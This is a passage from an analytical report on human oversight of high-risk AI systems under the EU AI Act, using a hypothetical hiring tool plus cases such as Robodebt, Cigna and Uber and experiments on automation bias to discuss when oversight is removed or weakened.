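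All four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. Gaube and colleagues instead judge effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Both approaches are useful here, because counting the errors that recruiters catch can show that oversight has weakened, and checking the four conditions can help identify the cause.

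Training makes the conditions easier to meet but is not one of them. Langer and colleagues report a working group's view that training, design and organisational arrangements are necessary for effective oversight but are not themselves oversight. That distinction matters little for tracking changes. If the vendor assumed in its risk assessment that recruiters had completed a two-day course, cancelling the course changes the mechanism.

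One change can also affect several conditions. Under severe time pressure, an overseer learns less about each case and may be unable to act in time. Sterz and colleagues also describe a conflict of roles in hiring, where the manager who should correct unfairness must also invite only the best candidates. If correcting unfairness requires inviting applicants who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason not to do it. Similarly, an overseer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful result stand, although being accountable can also make people more careful. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions to job design, including whether overseers find their contribution meaningful.

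### When several people share the work

The four conditions describe an individual, but few individuals can oversee a whole system. Gaube and colleagues describe at least three layers of oversight. People in the real-time layer deal with single outputs, people in the systemic layer look for patterns and repair the system, and people in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual duties. People in each layer monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and they can pass problems they cannot solve to another layer.

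Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hiring system that scores recorded video interviews from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes its transcription less accurate, especially if the applicant's first language is not English, and the errors can lower the score. A hiring manager sees a warning about sound quality and transcription errors, and can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. A technician watches a dashboard for shifts in the scores of different groups and can stop the scoring. Compliance officers judge whether a reported problem concerns fairness, and can also stop the scoring.

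If the employer switched off the technician's dashboard, the hiring manager would notice no difference, but nobody would be well placed to see that one group's scores were falling. Adding people also has risks. Gaube and colleagues, who documented the roles in this example, found that two formally designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

### The inventory for the hiring system

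The inventory below has six parts: person, information, time, authority, intervention function and record. The record should include both the action that the system proposed or took and the responsible person's final decision, as AESIA advises. If the retailer keeps only final decisions, nobody can later work out how often its recruiters disagreed with the ranking.

A part can also stop working without anyone altering it. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take over. If the operator then uses the car to transport children, that safeguard no longer works. They advise operators to reassess oversight whenever the use of a system changes. The retailer would face a similar problem if it opened shops abroad and its recruiters began to receive applications in a language they read poorly.

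The right-hand column gives examples of changes that could weaken each part. An improvement, such as a clearer explanation of the scores, would also change the mechanism.

| Part | What it does | What would count as changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Recruiters who know shop and warehouse work judge whether each marked applicant should be rejected | Assigning the task to staff without that experience; giving recruiters a target for filling vacancies that conflicts with careful checking; sharing a case between two recruiters without saying who decides |
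| Information | The application, the score and its explanation, warnings about unreadable formats and totals by group help recruiters and managers notice errors | Replacing the application with a summary; showing the score before the application; switching off a warning; updating the ranking but not the recruiters' training |
| Time | Recruiters can read an application and think about it before the rejection goes out | Doubling the number of applications per recruiter; sending rejections automatically after a day |
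| Authority | A recruiter's disagreement with the ranking settles what happens to the applicant | Requiring a manager's consent for each override; letting managers routinely restore the software's result |
| Intervention function | Recruiters can disregard a score, override a result, reverse a rejection or pause the ranking | Removing the pause button; adding several screens to an override; allowing recruiters to reverse rejections only after they have gone out |
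| Record | The log shows what the ranking proposed and what the recruiter decided, so that others can check how the two compare | Keeping only the final decision; deleting logs sooner; demanding a written reason for an override but not for a confirmation |

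## When oversight has been removed

A change to any part of that inventory can leave oversight in place. The AI Act does not define when oversight has been removed. A workable definition is that a change removes oversight when it leaves no person able in practice to perform an oversight function that existed before.

The definition applies to one function at a time, such as overriding a result or pausing the ranking, so a company can remove one and keep the others. Because the definition says "no person", reassigning the work is not removal. If the retailer moves its recruiters to other duties and trained agency staff confirm rejections with the same powers, someone is still performing the function. "In practice" means under ordinary working conditions. If the only recruiter is ill for a week and marked applications wait for her return, oversight continues. If the software sends the rejections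 anyway, nobody is performing the function that week.

Oversight can only be removed if it was there before, and the vendor's documentation may describe oversight that never existed. If the override button never worked, deleting it doesn't take away any control the recruiter had. But the vendor can't use that as a defence, because the system was defective from the start.

### Formal and functional removal

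A company formally removes oversight when it deletes the review step, the stop function or the overseer's post. A software release note or a staff plan usually records the change. In functional removal, the step remains but the people who carry it out cannot affect the outcome. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, describes such people as "formally involved but functionally unable" to monitor a system.

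Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override the category, but some local managers discouraged this and others prohibited it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, adds that the staff handbook warned advisers that the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer telling staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check.

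Advisers lost the ability to override when managers prohibited it, even though the software still had the function. If managers only discouraged overrides, an adviser willing to explain herself could still make one, so her oversight was weakened but not removed.

### Whether a powerless overseer counts

Functional removal arguably counts as removal, because Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system, and an overseer who cannot influence outcomes provides no effective oversight. If both premises are true, the vendor removes oversight whether it deletes the recruiter's step or leaves it in place without effect, even if the step is still called "human review".

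The argument holds whether "effectively" means that oversight must produce results or only that people must have a real opportunity to oversee, because someone who cannot affect anything has no such opportunity. Its premise helps establish whether oversight exists, but not who broke the law, because Article 14 binds only the provider. If the vendor supplies a working override but the retailer's managers forbid recruiters to use it, oversight has been removed, yet the vendor may still comply with Article 14. The retailer is more likely to be in breach, under Article 26.

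The other premise is too strong if "influence" means changing the case at hand. A technician who cannot alter any applicant's score still has influence if she can alert a manager with the authority to suspend the software, but her reports have no effect if the manager lacks that authority.

An overseer also needs to know when to intervene. A recruiter who has two seconds for each application can press a working override button but cannot tell which decisions to override. Pressing it at random would change outcomes without checking any of them. A better premise is that an overseer provides no effective oversight if she cannot detect errors, or if neither she nor anyone she can alert can act on them.

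Organisations can fairly complain that an authority could find they had removed oversight when nobody there had decided to. Whether a company deleted a step has a yes or no answer, but whether a step still works depends on workload, management and fatigue, which differ between offices and from week to week. A vendor has to declare conformity before it knows any of these. Regulators have not offered a numerical threshold. The Dutch Data Protection Authority considers that no single review time is right for all cases and warns that its document is not a checklist. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that respondents to the consultation asked for the legal status of the final guidance to be clarified.

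A purely formal test would be more certain, but a company could satisfy it by keeping the button and dropping everything that makes the button useful. A better way to narrow the uncertainty is to count oversight as removed only when overseers correct no more errors than if the step did not exist. Companies can measure this. Suppose the vendor plants 50 plainly suitable fictitious applicants among those marked for rejection. If recruiters reinstate ten, oversight exists, though it may be too weak. If they reinstate none, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the usual statistical rule for zero results in 50 trials. The retailer should then look for a cause, such as an impossible workload or managers who restore the software's result. A low but real detection rate should be treated as weakened oversight, for which the line remains uncertain.

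### The nominal human in data protection law

European data protection law addressed this problem before AI law did. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's recitals give the example of online recruitment without any human intervention. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

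Organisations therefore have a reason to put a person into the process, at least on paper. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a text from the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD), cites EU guidelines adopted in 2018, under which an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies an automatically generated profile without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated, and human oversight has been functionally removed.

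The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) went further on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency whose scores were at issue. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for her data, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but would not disclose the factors and their weights. It maintained that its business partners made the actual decisions.

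The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a consumer's loan when the score was poor. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, nobody would have owed the woman an explanation of the score, because the bank did not have one and the rule would not have covered SCHUFA. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person does not invoke it.

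If the retailer's recruiters reject nearly everyone the ranking marks, the score might count as the decision in the same way. The comparison is not exact, because SCHUFA involved a separate company that produced the score and kept its workings secret, while the retailer runs the ranking itself. The Court also did not examine how carefully bank staff had looked at applications. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the Court's conclusion rests on a factual finding about what banks did with the score. Bank staff might have been free to disagree with the scores but followed them because they were usually right. So a score can count as a decision under SCHUFA even though a person could have intervened, and the ruling alone doesn't prove that oversight has been removed.

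The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation, published in March 2025 and open for comments until 6 April, is more useful on what separates a real reviewer from a nominal one. It proposes that reviewers should be able to weigh facts that the algorithm lacks. In one example, software marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. If reviewers have no room for such judgements, the regulator considers that the decision may still be solely automated. The consultation also distinguishes formal from practical authority. A manager may see at once that an alert concerns the wrong employee but be unable to correct it because nobody has shown her how.

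The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests ways to check whether reviewers have any effect. An organisation can have them decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output, then compare the results. It can add randomly chosen people to those the algorithm selected, so that reviewers cannot assume everyone they review is a problem. It can also count how often reviewers reject an outcome, though the authority treats this only as a starting point for further investigation. The final guidance came out on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

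However, Article 22 concerns whether a machine alone made a particular decision about a particular person, while Article 14 concerns whether a system's design lets people control its risks while it is in use. Those risks include ones that have nothing to do with decisions about individuals, such as a robot arm hitting someone. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) likewise notes that data protection law and the AI Act provide for human intervention in different contexts.

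A company can therefore comply with Article 22 without complying with Article 14. If a recruiter reads every marked application properly, no rejection is solely automated. But if nobody can pause a ranking that has started to misread every CV in a certain format, a function listed in Article 14 is missing. An applicant's explicit consent can also lift the prohibition in Article 22, but Article 14 has no exception for consent. Cases under Article 22 are a good guide to whether a person is really involved in a decision, but they cannot establish that a system has enough oversight.

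### Robodebt, Cigna and Uber

Three well-documented cases from outside the EU show how human oversight has been removed and what can follow. None came under the AI Act, and two involved software much simpler than a modern AI system.

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services had long compared claimants' reported income with tax records. According to Barnold Law (2023), a legal blog, compliance officers used to manually review the mismatched files most likely to contain an overpayment, about 20,000 a year. After pilots in 2015, the department launched an online platform in September 2016 that raised debts automatically. The software divided a person's annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly earnings and compared the estimate with what the person had reported. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed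 benefits for six months, the software would estimate that they had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work. An officer could have seen this mistake by checking the person's payslips.

The department wanted to make as many of these interventions in a week as it had usually made in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, and 526,000 people received debt notices. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It found "no meaningful human intervention" in the calculation and notification of debts during the online phase (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt*, 2023). It also found that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm, which included contributing to the suicides of two young men.

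The EDPS gives a different account of Robodebt, in which staff were formally responsible for validating the notices but processed them without proper review because management put volume before accuracy. That would be functional removal of oversight. However, the Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses, and its finding is better evidence for the online phase, so Robodebt was mainly a formal removal. The averaging method was also itself unlawful, and officers told to apply it by hand would have raised many of the same false debts, though more slowly.

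In November 2019 the Australian government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. A court ruled against the Robodebt scheme that year, and a settlement of A$1.2 billion followed in 2020. The government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). It later accepted, at least in principle, all 56 of the Commission's recommendations. These included giving people affected by automated decisions a clear route to review and publishing the algorithms so that experts could examine them.

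The American health insurer Cigna kept a human step in its process for denying claims. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, ProPublica, March 2023) describes how software called PxDx compared each claim's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. Company doctors then signed off the mismatches as denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

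No doctor can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so nobody could have found an exception among these claims. Cigna disputed the report. It described PxDx as a simple sorting tool that sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. This affects how much harm the denials did, since patients faced bills rather than missed treatment, but the doctors' signatures were still not a check on individual claims. Patients could appeal, but an internal estimate for one test was that about 5% would. Members of Congress asked Cigna for information in May 2023, patients sued in California that July, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the lawsuit to continue.

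Uber's case is harder to classify. On 18 March 2018 one of its self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, was looking at her phone and, according to the EDPS, watching a television show. Until the autumn of 2017 Uber had put two people in each test car. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (November 2019), the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving.

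The investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. They also found that withdrawing the second operator had increased the demands on the remaining one and removed a safeguard against complacency. The driver could still take over by braking, but there was no longer a colleague in the car to notice when the driver stopped watching. Managers could review recordings of drivers afterwards but rarely did, and a later review could not have prevented this crash. Whether the change counts as removing oversight depends on whether this live check on the driver is listed as a separate function. A company that relies on two people should list it separately in its risk assessment.

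Uber suspended its tests after the crash and resumed them in December 2018 with two people in the car. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was the only person convicted, although Uber had decided to leave her alone in the car.

### Borderline cases

Suppose the vendor replaces the recruiter's confirmation with a second AI model that checks the first one's rejections. This removes human oversight, even if the second model catches more mistakes than the recruiter did, because no person now decides whether a rejection goes out. The European Commission's draft classification guidelines support this conclusion. Under these guidelines, several AI systems would count as one where their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, so the checking model would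 become part of the system that people have to oversee. But the Commission wrote this to stop companies from avoiding the high-risk class by splitting a system up, and it doesn't interpret Article 14 directly.

The lower error rate can still help the vendor meet the Act's accuracy requirement, and it leaves less risk for people to control. The vendor might then argue for a different human role, such as a manager who watches both models and can suspend them. But it would have to design and assess that role, and could not present the second model as the overseer. If the second model passes doubtful cases to a recruiter, human oversight remains only for those cases. The recruiter never sees the other applications, so a mistake that both models make will reach the applicant.

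If review moves from before the decision to after it, the reviewer can no longer override a rejection but can still reverse it. Article 14 lists the two powers as alternatives, so losing one doesn't prove a breach. Whether oversight remains depends on how much a reversal can still achieve. A recruiter who reads every rejection the next morning can correct nearly all mistakes while vacancies stay open, but there is no oversight left for an applicant whose job has gone to someone else. The EDPS similarly points out that when software picks out people for arrest, an officer may release a suspect after checking, but the arrest has already happened.

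Data protection law is stricter about this change. A person who intervenes before the decision can prevent it from being solely automated, but intervention afterwards is only one of the safeguards an organisation must provide when an exception allows it to automate. The retailer would therefore need to show that automating rejections was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on applicants' explicit consent. An update that moves the review by a single day could make a lawful process unlawful under Article 22, whatever its effect under Article 14.

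In the last case the stop function works, but only the vendor may use it. Article 14(4), in the European Commission's online text, requires the vendor to supply the system so that the people "to whom human oversight is assigned" can intervene or stop it. Under Article 26, the retailer assigns those people. If the retailer has assigned its own recruiters and they can only send the vendor a request, they have lost the function. The vendor's ability to stop the system doesn't make up for this, because its engineers may not know that anything is wrong, and the vendor may have commercial reasons to keep the system running.

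The vendor could answer that the text doesn't require overseers to be the retailer's employees. The retailer might contract the task to the vendor's engineers, who understand the software better than any recruiter. Oversight could then remain in place if the engineers are on duty whenever the ranking runs, can see what it is doing and must stop it when a recruiter asks, though having to telephone them would slow the process. Oversight is lost if the engineers may refuse, or if they answer only in office hours while rejections go out all night.

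The retailer could also stop using the software, which may be equivalent to a stop button if the tool only displays a ranking. But if the tool sends rejections from a queue on the vendor's servers, they will still go out after the recruiter closes the program. The EDPS recommends a formal mechanism that lets operators halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal. A recruiter who must first persuade another company to halt the system does not have that power.

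## Changes that weaken oversight without removing it

After a change, overseers may still correct some errors, so oversight remains in place, but they may correct far fewer than before. Such a change is a material modification if it appreciably alters how well oversight controls the risks it was meant to control, regardless of the size of the change. Putting the override button behind three extra screens alters only a few lines of code but may halve the number of overrides, while a complete redesign of the page may make no difference. A change that appreciably improves oversight is also a material modification, because the vendor did not assess the stronger check either.

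### Counting the errors that get through

Let N be the number of decisions, e the share of them that are wrong, c the share that a person reviews, and d the share of reviewed errors that the person catches and corrects. The number of errors that get through is then:

N · e · (1 − c · d)

Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 applications and the ranking wrongly marks 500 of them (5%) for rejection. The table compares four arrangements using invented catch rates.

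| Arrangement | Reviewed (c) | Caught (d) | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters read every marked application carefully | 100% | 60% | 300 | 200 |
| Recruiters hurry through every marked application | 100% | 20% | 100 | 400 |
| Recruiters read a random 10% carefully | 10% | 60% | 30 | 470 |
| Nobody reviews anything | 0% | – | 0 | 500 |

Hurrying doubles the number of wrongful rejections, although a recruiter still confirms every one. Carefully reviewing a 10% sample leaves even more, because nobody reads the other 90% of marked applications. The EDPS accepts that organisations with very high volumes may have to sample, but warns that reviewers then usually find harm after it has happened, and that people outside the sample get no help. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain. If recruiters picked the 10%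 of applications with the least certain rankings, and those contained 40% of the errors, careful reading would correct 120 errors and leave 380. For a targeted sample like this, c must be the share of errors reviewed, not the share of applications. A sample can also help indirectly, if its errors lead the vendor to a faulty rule.

The catch rate d depends on correcting errors as well as noticing them. Gaube and colleagues relate successful error detection to how visible the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. So d falls if recruiters notice fewer errors, or if they notice them all but can't get the result changed.

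The product c · d describes the oversight, while N · e describes the system. Suppose an update halves the ranking's errors to 250, and recruiters, who now rarely see a mistake, start to catch only 20% of them. As before, 200 errors get through, so total risk has not risen and applicants are no worse off today. But the oversight has weakened materially, because if a later update brings the error rate back to 5%, 400 errors will get through instead of 200.

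A vendor can decide in advance, from its risk assessment, how large a change counts as appreciable. For the hiring system, it might decide that 50 more wrongful rejections per 10,000 applications is too many, which corresponds to a fall in c · d from 60% to 50%. A maker of insulin pumps would presumably tolerate much less. The vendor should always compare the new level with the one it originally assessed. Five successive changes that each cut the catch rate by a tenth of its current value would bring it from 60% to about 35%, although no single change would lower it by more than six points.

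Recruiters can also overrule the ranking when it is right. Suppose it marks 4,000 applications, 3,500 of them correctly, and careful recruiters wrongly reinstate 4% of those. They then prevent 300 wrongful rejections but add 140 pointless interviews, which most people would think worthwhile. The same numbers would not be worthwhile if each wrong override meant a harmful dose of medicine. A full comparison therefore multiplies the number of missed errors by the harm each does, does the same for wrong overrides, and adds the results. A change that makes recruiters more suspicious of the ranking will usually reduce missed errors and increase wrong overrides.

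### What the count leaves out

The formula gives all errors equal weight. A wrongful rejection matters more to someone who has been out of work for a year than to someone applying for a second job, and recruiters may be catching the less serious errors.

An average can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 400 of the 500 wrongful rejections affect younger applicants and 100 affect older ones. If recruiters catch 70% of the first group and 20% of the second, they still correct 300 in all, and d is still 60%. But an older applicant whom the ranking wrongly marks has an 80% chance of staying rejected. A vendor should calculate d separately for each group that the system might disadvantage, and treat a fall in any group's d as material even if the overall d doesn't change.

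For some questions, there is no agreed definition of an error. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) give the example of fairness in hiring and ask whether the provider's interpretation of fairness would bind the deployer's overseer. Without an agreed right answer, it is hard to prove that automation bias distorted a decision, and they conclude that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. The count is therefore most reliable for plain mistakes, such as rejecting an applicant who meets every stated requirement.

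### How well people correct biased advice

Two experiments on hiring give an idea of how much discrimination human reviewers correct in ordinary conditions. One, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, comes from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train software to predict who would make a good employee or borrower. A "generic" version, which used gender and nationality, favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" version used neither gender nor nationality.

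The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third saw the fair software's grades and a third saw the generic software's. Those who saw grades knew which software had produced them, and the researchers had warned users of the generic software that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. All participants' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

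The professionals followed the generic software as readily as the fair one. Those who worked alone tended to favour women, whereas those with the generic software favoured men. The fair software removed the gender gap but not the bias by nationality. Participants often disagreed with the software, choosing the applicant with the clearly better grade only about 55% of the time, but their disagreements did not cancel its bias. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the software.

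In the other experiment, people followed the software much more closely. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 575 people in the United States to screen CVs online and got usable data from 528. In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Two candidates were White and two were from one other racial group, all about equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the simulated AI recommended only White candidates for well-paid jobs, participants favoured White candidates 90% of the time, compared with 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates.

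Those results allow a rough estimate of how much bias the participants corrected. An AI that always favours one group is 50 percentage points from an even split, and participants corrected only 9 to 15 of those points, depending on the job and the direction of the bias. When the bias was moderate, at levels modelled on real language models, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor still followed them in some conditions.

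The two studies found different results on how closely people follow software, probably partly because of their designs. Wilson and colleagues made the qualified candidates equally good, so following the AI looked harmless, while the professionals in Italy and Germany saw differences between applicants and had opinions about them. But participants in both studies failed to correct a bias that was spread over many decisions, none of which looked wrong by itself. More time per application may do little to help recruiters correct this kind of error, so a retailer that stops producing totals by group loses a check that careful reading of each application can't replace.

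Neither experiment compared a stronger form of oversight with a weaker one. Evidence on the effects of particular changes comes from other fields, mostly medicine and software.

### Less time and more cases

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affects experts' use of AI advice. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half the images. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one, and the rate was the same with and without the countdown (19 of 280 each time). But these mistakes were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points from the true value compared with 19 without it, so an error count alone would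 have missed this effect. The experts also gave the AI's figure more weight when they were short of time.

Other research on how time affects people's reliance on AI advice is mixed. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), on emergency medical services, cites studies in which people who had enough time after receiving an AI's advice followed it less blindly. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), also on emergency medicine, cites a study in which people with more time were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's.

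*Raising the Stakes* (2025) suggests how both could be true. In a diagnosis task, people who took longer had about three times the odds of standing by a correct answer against wrong advice, but 0.58 times the odds of accepting correct advice. If the same held for the hiring system, extra time would raise both the catch rate and the number of wrong overrides. The estimates are imprecise, and the first effect roughly disappears in the group with higher stakes. People also chose their own pace, so slowness may have been a sign of doubt rather than a cause of better judgement.

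Less time per case probably weakens oversight, but these studies don't show by how much. A retailer that cuts review time from five minutes to four would therefore need to test the effect, though a cut to a few seconds needs no test because no recruiter can read an application in that time.

Giving each overseer more cases has a similar effect, and may also lower the share of cases that anyone really reviews. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a reviewer who glances at each AI draft, judges how risky it looks and decides whether to check it properly. Checking one draft delays the rest, so as the queue grows, even a reviewer who isn't lazy should rationally demand stronger warning signs before checking anything. If the retailer doubles each recruiter's caseload, the log may therefore still record that recruiters confirmed 100% of rejections, even though c, counting only real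 reviews, has fallen well below that.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) adds field data from 400 people who did 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Reviews also took 3.5 times as long to come back, which the paper attributes to growing queues. Over the same period, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Approval of AI-written code rose with the reviewers' experience rather than with the date, which counts against the idea that the code had improved. But nobody independently checked whether the approved code was good, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved. The evidence on workload is moderate, and it all points towards weaker review.

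Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a defect with no outward sign. Participants fixed 12 of 24 such defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive. But if one correct task can have that effect, a vendor that makes its ranking more accurate should expect recruiters to become less alert, and should test them again after the update.

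### Changes to what the overseer sees

Batch approval lets a recruiter confirm many rejections with one click, but a recruiter cannot catch errors in applications that nobody opened. If recruiters read one marked application in twenty and confirm the rest together, c is 5%, and careful reading corrects 15 of the 500 errors. A screen that groups similar applications but still makes the recruiter open each one does not have this problem, and might help with comparisons.

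A pre-selected answer, such as a "reject" box already ticked when the page opens, is a subtler change. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes people reviewing AI-made video advertisements with the help of AI judges. When a reviewer accepted a judge's finding, the software filled in the type of problem, and reviewers left that type unchanged 91% of the time. The judge may often have been right, so this doesn't show how often reviewers should have changed it. Rosbach and colleagues offer better evidence of the underlying tendency to lean towards a supplied answer. In their analysis, the AI's figure counted for nearly as much in the final estimate as the expert's own earlier judgement. A ticked box probably lowers the catch rate, though no study here separates the effect of the box from that of the recommendation behind it.

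In the opposite design, the overseer decides first and then sees the output. The EDPS reports that some radiology departments work this way, and suggests that auditors check which order works better. Deciding first takes longer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes a study in which people under time pressure were faster and about as accurate when they saw the AI's advice first. A retailer whose recruiters switch from deciding first to seeing the score first may therefore lose little accuracy when they are rushed, and more when they have time to think.

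Adding explanations to an AI system's output may weaken human oversight. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied on AI predictions more when a language model explained them than when they saw the predictions alone. The added reliance was largely in cases where the AI was wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. When the software recommended the wrong drug and gave a simple, readable explanation, the clinicians chose significantly worse. The EDPS also cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance, especially when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to follow.

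Dropping explanations could lower, raise or not change the share of errors that recruiters catch, so a vendor can't call the change harmless or harmful without testing it on its own users. Even if that share stays the same, a recruiter without an explanation can't see that a candidate lost 20 points for a career break, and so can't report the rule responsible.

Raising an alert threshold can weaken oversight where people see only the cases that the software flags. Suppose the retailer moved to that arrangement, the flagged applications contained 70% of the errors, and recruiters caught 60% of those, or 210. If the vendor raises the threshold so that the flagged applications contain only half the errors, recruiters have to catch 84% of them to do as well. Fewer false alarms may make recruiters more attentive, and the EDPS lists alert fatigue among the things auditors should examine, but an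 improvement from 60% to 84% would be surprising. The loss of coverage is certain, but any gain in attention has to be measured. Flags can also miss errors, as in the advertising review, where the AI judge had flagged 91% of the scenes in which reviewers marked the product as wrong and the reviewers found the rest on their own.

### Consent, targets and training

Requiring a manager's consent for every override means that a correction can also fail because the recruiter doesn't ask or the manager refuses. Suppose recruiters notice 300 of the 500 errors, ask for consent in 70% of those cases because asking takes effort, and get it 80% of the times they ask. They then correct 168 errors, so the catch rate falls from 60% to about 34% even though they notice as many errors as before. The evidence for such an effect comes from cases and interviews, not experiments. Advisers in Polish job centres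 stopped correcting profiles when managers discouraged it, and the professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed were unwilling to challenge their organisation's guidelines.

A second opinion can also improve oversight. The EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle" for critical decisions, in which a second person checks the first person's decision or both judge separately without seeing each other's answer. But a second review can weaken oversight if a manager checks overrides and not confirmations, because agreeing with the software becomes the easy option. Checking a mixture of both avoids this.

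A target for agreement with the system caps the number of errors reviewers can correct. If the retailer tells recruiters to agree with the ranking 98% of the time, they can reinstate at most 80 of the 4,000 marked applications. Even if all 80 were wrongly marked, that would correct only 16% of the 500 errors and leave 420, however skilled the recruiters are and however long they read. The experiments don't test such targets, but the cap follows from arithmetic. Volume targets limit corrections less directly, by leaving less time for each review, and Robodebt is the best-documented warning about them.

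Cutting training is harder to judge because training varies. The EDPS advises showing overseers real examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which seeing failures during training reduced automation bias. General experience is a poor substitute for this training. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists with more years in the job relied somewhat less on the AI, but the EDPS describes a study of 27 radiologists in which wrong suggestions harmed accuracy at every level of experience. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that hiring experience made a difference. In their study, people who took an unconscious bias test before screening were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job, though the individual comparisons were not statistically significant. A retailer probably lowers the catch rate if it cancels practice on the ranking's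 known faults, though the evidence for this is fairly thin. Cancelling a general talk on AI may have no effect.

### If the oversight was weak to begin with

A retailer could cite the hiring experiments in its own defence, arguing that if recruiters correct almost none of a ranking's bias, halving their time does applicants almost no harm. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), by the Commission's own researchers, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

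The retailer could go further and argue that weaker oversight would improve decisions because people make the results worse. Most of the professionals in that study would have earned significantly more by following the software every time, and some overrode the fair version to suit their own preferences.

The point about earnings is weaker than it looks. Participants earned money when the applicant they chose did well at sums or repaid a loan. The generic software predicted this slightly better than the fair software did, partly by using gender and nationality, so following its advice would have been profitable but discriminatory. Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights, so the retailer can't settle the matter by counting correct predictions.

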